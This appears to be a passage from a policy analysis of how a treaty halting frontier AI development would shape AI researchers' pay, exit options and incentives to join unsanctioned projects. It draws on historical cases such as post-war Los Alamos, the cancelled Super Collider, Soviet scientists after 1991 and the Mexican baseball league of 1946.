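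The gap between industry and university pay is smaller further down the scale. From 2011 to 2021, men who did AI research averaged about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged about $113,000 and $77,000. Most of these people never worked on a frontier model. Someone leaving Anthropic, where the average employee costs $1.28 million a year, would probably lose more than half their pay even in one of the best university jobs.

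Some professors also work for companies, and Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs have supplied a growing share of AI academics' income since about 2017. The true share is higher, because the study's records leave out most consulting fees. A treaty would end any consulting on frontier models, so university researchers could lose income too.

Nearly all the evidence on moves between universities and industry is about people leaving universities. The share of AI researchers who worked in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Young researchers moving to large, long-established companies accounted for most of the recent increase in departures. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. The model implied that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers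 were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with average citations who were ten years in.

Returning to academia could be harder than leaving it. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65 percent fewer papers a year, while their earnings rose 63 percent relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. A hiring committee that counts recent papers might therefore prefer a less able candidate who had stayed in academia. Research skills would transfer well, but experience running enormous computing clusters would be of little use in a department without them.

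If the treaty limited only compute, most university AI research could continue, although the level of the limit would matter. Sanders and Schneier recommend that universities follow the example of Apertus, an open language model that Swiss public institutions built without trying to compete with frontier companies. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this version needed about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A successor trained with the same amount of compute would exceed the Consortium's limit of 10^24 but fall well below the Forethought draft's limit of 10^27.

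### Permitted AI work

Permitted AI work would probably pay better than a university and use more of a frontier researcher's skills. China gives an early indication of how researchers might move when few companies do frontier work. Recruiters there say only about a dozen companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a general model. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the leading internet companies in the past year.

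Many of them went to work on applications. Wu Tian, a vice president of Baidu, left after nearly two decades to run the central AI institute at Sany, which makes heavy machinery. Others founded companies that build AI agents or video tools. Carmakers, drug companies and industrial groups have also started competing for these researchers. These employers judge candidates on whether they can use AI to cut costs on a factory line, and care little about academic test scores. A researcher who spent five years improving pre-training might do badly in their interviews.

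Core specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance's model unit, DeepSeek or Moonshot routinely get 10 million yuan a year ($1.39 million) or more in cash and equity. Recruiters say a senior DeepSeek researcher would expect at least twice that to move. But these salaries go to people who can train leading general models, and a ban would remove most of the employers competing for them. ChinaTechNews gives no separate figure for pay at Sany or a carmaker. It reports that small AI start-ups now match or exceed the cash pay of the big companies, which suggests that some application work can pay frontier salaries while frontier employers are still competing for the same people.

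The Chinese market absorbed about a hundred senior people over a year. A treaty could displace thousands at once, and the best jobs in permitted AI work would be filled first.

### If the ban covers algorithms

A compute limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Sudden advances would weaken the limit faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

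A draft treaty to halt frontier AI development restricts research on training methods as well as large training runs, because a group with a good enough algorithm could reach the frontier without breaking the compute limit. The restrictions also cover research on training a model across scattered sites. A sole legal project would face the same difficulty if a university group found such an algorithm. Under the draft, an international body would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which would be banned. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research.

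Restricting research on training methods would make it much harder for specialists in them to leave for universities. A professor could lose the right to teach the subject, supervise doctoral students in it or publish a discovery. Companies could still build specialised products, but a researcher who found a cheaper way to train a medical model might have found one that works for any model. Some companies would avoid hiring people likely to make such discoveries.

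The draft's enforcement measures could also discourage employers from hiring former researchers. The measures include interviews with people who used to do restricted research, monitoring of where they work, and auditors from the United States and China inside some high-risk organisations. A machinery company might turn down a former OpenAI researcher to avoid having an auditor on site.

| Destination | Skills that carry over | Lawful work with a compute limit alone | Lawful work if algorithm research is banned too |
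|---|---|---|---|
| University | Designing experiments, theory, teaching | AI research below the limit | Applications and the study of existing models |
| Permitted AI work | Engineering, adapting and running models | Any model or product below the limit | Specialised products and existing general models |
| Quantitative finance | Statistics, optimisation, large computer systems | Trading models below the limit | Trading models that do not advance general AI |
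| Other sciences | Mathematics, programming, use of AI tools | Ordinary research | Ordinary research, including specialised AI tools |
| Retirement | None needed | Private study | Private study outside the banned topics |

An algorithm ban would thus give the project more power over pay than a compute limit alone would. The researchers who know most about training general models would find it hardest to leave, because they could not legally use that knowledge anywhere else.

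### Finance, other sciences and retirement

Trading firms and frontier laboratories want some of the same skills. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought large numbers of AI chips for its trading. Pay in finance is harder to compare, because many of the leading firms are private and bonuses vary with trading profits. For people whose skills suit the work, finance may be the most dependable of the well-paid exits, because funds pay people for what they add to profits, and an AI treaty would not directly reduce that. But funds would still have a limited number of jobs, and an excellent trainer of language models might be a mediocre trader.

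Other sciences would leave a researcher the most legal freedom but usually pay much less. Moving into biology or climate research might also mean spending several years learning a new subject. Young people already in some of those fields are looking for ways out. *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed young American biomedical scientists and found that barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier.

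Retirement brings in no salary, but hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already have enough to live on. Returning to the field later may be hard. If training methods improve at the estimated rate that Scher and colleagues cite, someone who came back after three years would find that the same result took about a twenty-seventh of the computing, and would have much to relearn.

### Los Alamos after the war

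Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, shrank from 3,000 staff at its wartime peak to about 1,000 by October 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. That fall overstates how many people chose to leave. The official *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) explains that the laboratory had to replace about 1,600 enlisted men as the armed forces discharged them.

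All eight of the wartime Los Alamos division leaders whom Truslow and Smith list, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, left between November 1945 and February 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fission Bomb Research*, senior people mostly went back to their old university posts and younger ones to graduate school. Weapons work languished until the summer of 1946.

Universities were rebuilding depleted departments and offered some physicists large salaries. Scientists also had other reasons to leave. Nobody knew whether the laboratory would survive, some scientists thought it should close, and many families resented living under Army administration on an isolated mesa. In the winter the water pipes froze, and trucks had to bring water up from the Rio Grande.

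The laboratory responded with a new salary scale in February 1946, intended to attract people who had earned more elsewhere. It also had to offer a premium for work on the bomb tests at Bikini, which were unpopular with scientists. It kept in touch with many of those who had left by hiring them as consultants. A sole legal project could also hire former staff as consultants, and might then keep much of their knowledge even if many people resigned.

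Frontier AI researchers would be lucky to find universities so eager for them. They might also share the disappointment of the atom bomb's designers. Time's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world* reported in 1946 that the designers had hoped to return to pure and free research, but few had succeeded.

### Physicists without the Super Collider

In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas that employed 190 physicists with doctorates. The last of them left in June 1995, according to *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (Physics Today, 1995). The article cites an estimate from Science magazine that about half had found work outside physics. Science published that estimate a year after the cancellation, when some were still at the site, so the final share may have been different.

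Their fortunes varied widely. Fred Gilman, the laboratory's deputy director, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Jim Dunlea, who had worked on one of the detectors, told Physics Today that employers had trouble understanding what he could do. A consulting firm whose president had once been a physicist eventually hired him, and he was soon working at Fidelity Investments in Boston. George Yost, a former leader of the same detector project, taught himself a programming language and hoped for contract work.

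People with a secure post elsewhere suffered least. The Harvard Crimson reported that most of the Harvard professors involved could turn to other projects, while two engineers lost their jobs. The Scientist's *Notebook* noted that American physicists who wanted to continue the same research looked to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

The closest parallel in AI would come at the start of a treaty, when the companies closed their frontier teams and the project hired only some of the staff. Those it rejected would have one advantage over the physicists, because employers already understand what AI skills are for. But the only rival projects they could join would be unsanctioned, whereas the physicists could lawfully work on a rival machine in Switzerland.

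### Soviet scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its scientists lost the state funding they depended on. The Russian government estimated that between 1991 and 1993 the number of researchers fell by 6.5 percent in the Academy of Sciences, 31 percent in industrial research and 35 percent in higher education. Some emigrated to the United States, Israel or Europe, and others left science. Western governments feared that weapons scientists would work for hostile states, but the best evidence on what kept people in research comes from scientists doing basic research.

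In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. To qualify, a scientist needed three papers in leading journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists whose third most recent paper appeared in 1988, and who therefore qualified, with those whose third appeared in 1987 and who did not. The two groups had similar careers up to then, so the money probably caused any later difference between them.

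About half of the scientists who just missed the grant cutoff were still publishing between 1998 and 2002. Ganguli estimates that a grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. The estimate is less secure because many eligible people never got a grant. Passing the cutoff raised the chance of receiving one by only 15 points, so the two groups' publishing rates differed by about six points, and the calculation attributes all of that difference to the extra people who received grants. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), also concludes that the grants made scientists significantly more likely to stay.

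The effect of the money depended on what other options people had. Outside Moscow, where there were few good jobs, it kept many in science. In Moscow, where private employers and other funders offered alternatives, it had no detectable effect on whether people stayed in science. It did seem to reduce emigration from Moscow by 32 percentage points among those who went on publishing.

This is the pattern monopsony theory predicts. It is also encouraging for anyone who wants to keep displaced AI researchers in lawful research, though the sums would be larger. At Anthropic's average, 5,000 researchers would cost $6.4 billion a year. The results may not apply to star researchers with offers from abroad, because the scientists in Ganguli's comparison had published about three papers in six years.

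Soros meant the grants as a stopgap. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that other donors had not followed with more permanent support. According to a scientist's personal account in The Moscow Times (2023), many trained people came back only when Russian science paid properly again, by about 2015. Physics and mathematics may change slowly enough for someone to return after many years away, but frontier AI may change too quickly for that.

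### What secrecy costs

Many researchers accept lower pay for work they can publish. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern tested this by comparing the job offers that individual biologists had received, and found that employers that allowed publication offered less. He had to compare offers to the same person because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which hides the trade-off in ordinary salary data. Sanders and Schneier put the discount at roughly 20 percent.

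If that figure applied to AI, a project that forbade publication would have to pay $1 million to match an $800,000 job that allowed it. The premium might be smaller for people who already work at OpenAI or Anthropic, since they have accepted limits on what they publish, and larger for the academics a safety project would also want to recruit.

Publications also show other employers what a person can do. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Someone who had spent five years at the Consortium, with no papers and a legal duty not to describe the work, would be in Dunlea's position or worse. Secrecy could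 therefore weaken researchers' outside options even if they were free to take any lawful job.

### Contracts and borders that block exit

The non-compete clause that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would stop former staff from joining "similar AI projects". A treaty would already ban frontier work at other employers in the member states, so the clause would mainly restrict moves to permitted AI work. It could in theory also apply to an unsanctioned project in a country outside the treaty, but that country's courts would have little reason to enforce it. The clause would therefore do the most harm to staff who wanted to leave and obey the law.

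Many of the people concerned are also unfamiliar with such clauses. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuse to enforce them against employees. Google DeepMind has reportedly used them in Britain, in some cases for up to a year, while continuing to pay the people bound by them.

Blocking exit could let the project train people and trust them with secrets without losing them, but it could also deter candidates who foresee the restriction. For example, a researcher might earn $800,000 a year in permitted AI work, while the project offers $1 million a year for three years. A non-compete clause would then keep the researcher out of AI for two years, in a job paying $300,000 a year. Joining would bring in $3.6 million over the five years, compared with $4 million for staying in permitted work, so the researcher would refuse. Without the clause, the researcher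 could return to permitted work after the project and earn $4.6 million in total.

The project could keep the clause and still attract this researcher by raising its offer to about 1.13. But once they had joined, the clause would cut their outside option from 0.8 to 0.3. If they were worth 2.0 to the project and the two sides split the surplus equally, renegotiating would give them 1.15 instead of 1.40. A careful candidate would want the salary guaranteed in writing for the whole period, but a less careful one would join without noticing the risk.

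In 1946, Los Alamos ran something close to a test of how a mild obstacle to leaving affects staff. It had paid for the journey home of anyone who left, and in May it announced that it would stop doing so in September. Truslow and Smith report that the undecided then either left or committed themselves, as the managers had expected. The policy probably helped the laboratory to plan but hurried some people out. New housing and a law that secured the laboratory's future arrived in the same year, so the travel rule cannot fully explain why staffing became steadier afterward.

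Governments can also stop people from leaving the country. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says core staff have rarely left DeepSeek. Travel limits are a doubtful explanation, because most people who left other Chinese companies joined employers inside China, which they could do without a passport.

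Soviet scientists had also rarely been able to travel abroad, and many emigrated once they could. The restriction had delayed their departure but hadn't made them want to stay. Soros's grants then reduced emigration from Moscow without restricting travel.

Stopping staff from leaving would probably work best on the first recruits, who would join when the treaty closed their old jobs and might have little choice. It would work least well on students deciding whether to enter the field, because they could still choose medicine, finance or permitted AI work, and a project meant to last for decades would need them. Secrecy duties limited to particular facts, with paid leave for the few people who know the most sensitive ones, would protect most of what a general non-compete clause protects and deter fewer students.

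### Alignment research outside the project

Founders of a safety project might worry most about losing people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. A resignation is a complete loss to the field only if the person stops working on alignment. If 100 alignment researchers left and 40 continued elsewhere at half their former productivity, the field would lose the equivalent of 80 people. The loss could be smaller still if independent groups noticed mistakes the project had missed. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress than a single centre.

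Proponents of the Consortium expect outside researchers to concentrate on fundamental problems, such as mechanistic interpretability (working out which internal computations produce a model's behaviour) and formal proofs that a system will stay within set limits. In some versions of their plan, the Consortium would run a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely under supervision.

Much of this work needs no new frontier model. A ban on training new models would not by itself stop a university from studying the inner workings of existing ones such as DeepSeek-R1, testing whether they deceive their users, or checking whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

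Outsiders could not test whether their methods still worked on the project's newest systems. Some abilities and failures appear only in more capable models, and Hausenloy and colleagues point out that others became known only after millions of people had used a system. This would matter less if the Consortium spent years rebuilding today's abilities in a safer form, because outside researchers would be studying models of similar power. But outsiders' work could soon be out of date if MacAskill's project trained models several times larger than any before.

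The law might cause more trouble than the lack of models. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers began largely as alignment research, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a regulator might treat the next such method as a banned improvement in general-purpose AI. Hausenloy and colleagues see a similar danger in their own programme. A technique that lets a small model match a large one might be safer inside the Consortium, but applying it to the largest existing models could make them much more capable.

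A non-compete clause that covered "similar AI projects" might bar former staff from all outside alignment work, so the field would lose everyone who resigned. An exemption for alignment work would fix that, but secrecy would still waste effort. For example, a university group might spend two years on an approach that had already failed at the project, and a former employee who told them so could go to prison.

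Independent alignment jobs outside the project would also need funding. If governments funded them at $400,000 a year, some people who could not bear to work on the project would stay in the field. The project's own alignment staff could then ask for higher salaries, because they too would have a better alternative. The same governments would be paying those salaries, which would give them a financial reason to keep independent alignment research small.

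## Joining an unsanctioned project for higher pay

Universities, hedge funds and makers of permitted AI products could offer a researcher other lawful work, but only an unsanctioned project could offer frontier work outside the sole legal project. Some people would probably join an unsanctioned project if the pay were high enough, and how high would depend a great deal on where the project was.

### Hidden and open projects

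A hidden project inside a member state would break that state's law. Its staff could go to prison, and they would have to hide their work from tax inspectors, neighbours and former colleagues. An open project in a state outside the treaty would be legal there, so it could advertise posts and pay salaries into ordinary bank accounts. If China stayed outside at first, as in MacAskill's plan, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would become open unsanctioned projects without changing what they do.

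A member government might also secretly back a hidden project, which Scher and colleagues list among the ways their draft treaty could fail. The local police would then not want to arrest anyone. Staff would be at risk only if foreign intelligence services found them or a later government withdrew its support.

### The offer a researcher would need

In a 1968 article, the economist Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to break the law much as they decide whether to take a job. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that article, assumes that someone commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time in other ways. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

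For a researcher with an offer from an unsanctioned project, let w be the pay offered and p the chance of punishment. F is the money equivalent of the punishment, so it includes the value the person puts on their freedom. The moral and personal cost of joining, m, covers guilt, lost friends and the trouble of moving a family. If anyone caught also loses the pay, the researcher joins when:

(1 − p)w − pF − m > legal pay

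The inputs here are illustrative, with amounts in millions of dollars a year. Legal pay is 1.15, as it was for the researcher in the earlier bargaining example who had only a university post to fall back on. Suppose p is 0.2, F is 10 and m is 1. The expected punishment, pF, is then 2.0, so 0.8w must exceed 1.15 + 2.0 + 1, or 4.15. The project must therefore offer more than about 5.2.

| Situation (m is 1 throughout) | Legal pay | p | F | Offer must exceed |
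|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden project | 1.15 | 0.2 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Hidden project, higher legal pay | 1.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 6.1 |
| Hidden project, double the chance of punishment | 1.15 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Hidden project, double the punishment | 1.15 | 0.2 | 20 | 7.7 |
| Open project in a non-member state | 1.15 | 0 | none | 2.15 |

An open project could recruit this researcher for less than half what a hidden one would have to pay. Some Chinese salaries may already be high enough, since recruiters think a senior DeepSeek researcher would expect at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) to move. Member states could still deter people from joining an open project, for example by arresting recruits who came home. If the researcher would give up 0.5 a year to visit their parents safely, the offer would have to exceed 2.65.

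Raising legal pay from 1.15 to 1.9 increases the offer the hidden project must make by less than doubling the chance of punishment does. But the table understates the effect of pay because it holds F constant. Becker points out that prison costs people more if they could earn more outside. Suppose F consists of five years' lost pay plus 4.25 for the loss of freedom. F would then be 10 for someone earning 1.15 and 13.75 for someone earning 1.9, and the hidden project would have to offer the better-paid researcher about 7.1 instead of 6.1.

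Doubling the chance of punishment also raises the required offer more than doubling the punishment does, but only because a researcher who is caught loses the pay. If the researcher kept it, as Becker's offender keeps the gains, doubling either would raise the required offer from 4.15 to 6.15. Becker also shows that people who dislike risk respond more to harsher punishment, and people who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Studies of American felonies in the 1960s usually found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect, but well-paid scientists may respond differently to the threat of prison than the people in those studies.

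The moral cost will vary most between people, and for some it could be negative. A researcher might think the ban is wrong, or come from a country outside the treaty and want it to lead in AI. If m were −1, an open project would need to offer only a little over 0.15, so this person would take a pay cut of almost a million dollars to join, and a moderate raise at the legal project would not keep them.

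### What an unsanctioned project could afford

A researcher who would join for 5.2 will join only if somebody will pay that much. A frontier researcher's value depends on having models to train, which requires chips that a treaty could make hard to get. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, member states would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to states outside the treaty. They think such controls are feasible because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the memory. Inside member states, any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

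A project short of chips might still gain a lot from skilled researchers if they could make up for the missing compute by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. But someone eventually has to test the ideas on large models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labor can replace compute. They asked whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips, but the answer also matters to a human researcher whose employer cannot buy more.

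Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour from how the ratio of compute to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. A value above 1 means compute and labour are substitutes, and a value near zero means more of one is almost useless without more of the other.

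Whitfill and Wu's first model uses the amount of research compute and gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second model instead uses the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. As those AI models grow, each experiment needs more compute. This second model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations gave opposite answers, and Whitfill and Wu do not say which is right. Both estimates assume that research always used a third as much compute as training, a ratio reported only for OpenAI in 2024. The assumption is worse for the second model, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

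The two answers imply very different pay. Suppose a researcher is worth 2.0 a year at the legal project, an unsanctioned project has a hundredth as much compute per researcher, and compute and labour have equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula. The researcher would still be worth about 1.3 a year to the unsanctioned project with an elasticity of 2.58, but one more researcher would add nothing if the elasticity were zero.

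Neither figure would justify an offer of 5.2, or even 2.15. To offer 5.2 in the more favourable case, the unsanctioned project would have to value the same research about four times as highly as the legal project did. A government afraid of falling behind might value it that highly, but a private group hoping to sell a product in secret probably would not.

More efficient algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would the treaty's limit on training. Sixteen H100s running continuously at a realistic speed can do roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, a one-year run on the same chips five years from now could achieve what would take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. That is ten times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B.

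Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms do not let a company run more experiments at the frontier, because they also make its largest models more demanding to match. This applies to a company trying to stay ahead, but a hidden project that only wanted to reproduce today's most dangerous abilities would have a fixed target, and every gain in efficiency would bring that target closer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats such gains as equivalent to more chips but leaves open whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back.

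An unsanctioned project might therefore make its largest offers to people who knew an efficient method that others did not. Hiring someone who could cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, as the transformer did, might be worth as much to a small project as having seven times as many chips. A second person with the same knowledge would be worth much less. The project might make a few enormous offers and have no reason to hire hundreds of people, particularly if AI agents could do some of the routine work on its existing chips.

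### Chip engineers recruited to China

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep these machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. But Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Two people familiar with the project said that former ASML engineers built it, and that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them.

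In 2019, China started a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad. Signing bonuses started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and recruits could get help buying a home. One veteran engineer received a generous bonus and an identity card in a false name, then met former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases at the laboratory.

Money was evidently part of the offer, but it is hard to tell how much it mattered, because Reuters quotes none of the recruits on why they went. The team included recently retired Chinese-born engineers, whom recruiters favoured because they knew a great deal and faced fewer professional constraints. In the decision model, these engineers had no salary to give up, and moving may have been a small personal burden or even a benefit. National loyalty or a wish to return home could have mattered as much as the bonus. Nothing suggests that they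 were desperate for work.

The chance of punishment was also low. ASML's employees sign secrecy agreements, but these are hard to enforce across borders, and European privacy law limits how closely the company can track former staff. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with the government's support. Reuters could not determine whether ASML had taken legal action against anyone who worked on the prototype.

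Equipment did limit what the recruits could achieve. The machine produces extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip by December 2025, largely because the team could not get optics as good as those the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A shortage of compute might slow an unsanctioned AI project in the same way. But the chip engineers salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries, so the restrictions on equipment were far from complete.

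### Project Raven

Project Raven was a hacking unit that helped the United Arab Emirates spy on its enemies. Until early 2016, an American company ran it with permission from the US State Department. The Emirati government then transferred the work to a local competitor that lacked the necessary expertise. The competitor hired the unit's American managers, who kept working in the same building at the same terminals, but without an American licence.

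According to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with three of the managers, the new employer offered "higher compensation packages" than the old one, an American company. The agreement gives no salaries, so the size of the raise is unknown. Pay clearly mattered, but it was not the only consideration. The American company was losing the contract, and managers who refused to move might have lost their jobs or at least the work they knew. For those who moved, the daily routine would have changed very little, which probably made the move feel like a small moral compromise.

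All three had served in the US armed forces and held security clearances, yet loyalty to the United States did not stop them. Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* calls them all former intelligence operatives, but according to the agreement, one of them, Daniel Gericke, never worked in American intelligence.

In September 2021, more than five years after they changed employers, the three men agreed to pay penalties of $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000, based on what they had earned, and avoided a trial. If a penalty only takes away the pay, F is zero, and a hidden project with p at 0.2 would have to offer about 2.7 instead of 5.2. The real penalty was somewhat harsher, because the men can also never hold an American security clearance or work for the Emirati security services again, and for three years they had to get approval before taking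 any job that involved hacking.

### Russian scientists after the Soviet collapse

The best evidence on how unemployment and loyalty affect such decisions comes from Russia, where state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes and found that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005). The Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, gives the figure as 21 percent and lists the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea.

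Western grants seemed to make scientists less willing to consider such a move. Of those who had received one, 12 percent would consider it, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. Scientists with only Russian grants were also more willing to go than those with Western ones, so contact with foreign colleagues may have mattered as well as money.

The grants may not explain the whole result, because Western funders chose whom to support and may have favoured scientists who already had friends in the West or better prospects at home. The American programme whose results the survey was assessing also paid for it. The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons refused to let the researchers into its institutes. Saying that one would consider a job in Iran is also very different from building a weapon there.

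Far fewer people seem to have gone than said they might. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Most scientists in the survey felt responsible for how others used their research and put Russia's interests above their own. Most also approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Unemployment and low pay tempted scientists to go, but loyalty appears to have been one reason so few did.

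A few Russian scientists were desperate enough to approach foreign governments themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that Igor Domaradskij, the former director of a biological research institute at Obolensk, offered to sell his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992 because he needed work. A treaty that closed most frontier laboratories at once could put some AI researchers in a similar position, though most would have better legal alternatives than the Russian scientists had.

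An international project could not assume its staff would feel the same loyalty. Russian scientists who thought of their country's interests had a reason to stay in Russia. A Chinese researcher at a project that China had refused to join might feel that loyalty to China was a reason to leave.

### Baseball players who went to Mexico

In 1946 American baseball players faced a choice much like the one between the legal project and an open project abroad. The reserve clause bound each player to one team. Jorge Pasquel, a wealthy businessman who ran the Mexican League, offered them far more than their teams paid. In March the commissioner of American baseball warned that anyone who went would face a five-year ban.

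According to Guerrieri's *Jorge Pasquel*, 21 major-league players were on Mexican teams that season. The biggest stars refused. Ted Williams turned down $100,000, more than twice his American salary, and Hank Greenberg turned down $120,000.

Pay alone does not explain who went to the Mexican League. Max Lanier, a successful pitcher earning $10,500 in St. Louis, accepted a $25,000 signing bonus and $20,000 a year for five years (RetroSimba, 2019). That was about 2.4 times his existing pay over the same period. His team-mate Stan Musial, then on $13,500, was offered a $50,000 bonus and another $125,000 over five years (Appel, 2014, *The Mexican League raids and the temptation of Stan Musial*). This was about 2.6 times his existing pay, but he stayed. He may have expected a raise, and by the next season he was earning $31,000. As a star, he also had more to lose from a ban.

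Danny Gardella, an outfielder, had less to lose. The New York Giants had offered him $5,000 for the season, and Pasquel offered nearly double his old pay. Mandell (2006), in *Danny Gardella and the Reserve Clause*, quotes him complaining of the "shabby treatment" he had received from the Giants. Resentment removed any loyalty that might have kept him in New York. Both Gardella and Lanier had American teams that wanted them, so unemployment was not their main motive.

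The Mexican League could not keep paying such salaries. Its stadiums were small, and it lost about $400,000, roughly what it had spent to bring in the Americans. Most of them soon wanted to return, but the ban was still in force. Gardella ended up playing in Quebec and working as a hospital orderly for $36 a week. He sued, and in 1949 the owners lifted the ban and paid him $60,000 to drop the case. About half of that money went to legal fees.

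American teams also introduced a minimum salary of $5,000, a pension plan and a 25 percent limit on pay cuts. SABR's *1946 Winter Meetings* attributes these concessions partly to the Mexican League and partly to an attempt to unionise the Pittsburgh team. Even so, they show that a rival outside a monopoly's control can raise pay for people who never join the rival.

### Pay, stipends, penalties and monitoring

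Raising the chance of detection is probably a better deterrent to joining a hidden project than raising legal pay. In the illustrative model, doubling the chance of detection, p, to 0.4 raises the offer a hidden project must make to 10.3. To get the same result through pay alone, with F unchanged, legal pay would have to rise from 1.15 to 5.2. That raise would cost about $6.1 billion a year for 1,500 researchers. If governments could double the chance of detection for less, they should do that before raising pay.

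Detection matters much less for a project that operates openly under a government that would not punish its staff. Each extra dollar of legal pay would raise the offer such a project had to make by only a dollar, but member states would have few other ways to influence a person's choice besides restricting travel and chips.

Higher pay at the legal project would not reach the people it had rejected, who might be the cheapest for an unsanctioned project to recruit. Suppose one of them earns $0.3 million a year at a university. With the same moral cost as before, an open project could attract this person for a little over $1.3 million a year, and a hidden one for about $4.1 million. A stipend of $0.4 million on top of the university salary would raise those figures to $1.7 million and $4.6 million. Paying the stipend to 1,000 people would cost $400 million a year.

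The International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet scientists this kind of support. The United States, Russia and other governments agreed in 1992 to set it up in Moscow, and it began work in 1994. It paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research and put them in touch with colleagues abroad. Hollon's *From Russia, with Labs* describes its job as managing the risk that weapons would spread. Soros's grants applied the same idea privately to basic science and kept many Soviet scientists in research.

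The Center paid scientists to work rather than just to stay away from weapons, which may have been wise. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61 percent agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses. An AI researcher with interesting alignment work and colleagues who respected it would probably find it harder to leave for a secret laboratory than one paid to do nothing. But such a programme needs the host government's consent. Nearly twenty years after the Center's founding, WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reported that Russia intended to withdraw from it.

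A government can double a prison sentence without hiring more investigators, but Becker warns that judges and juries may then be less willing to convict, which would lower p, the probability of conviction. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to people who deliberately try to build superintelligence at everyone else's expense. Such a charge might be hard to prove against an engineer who had only kept a hidden project's computers running.

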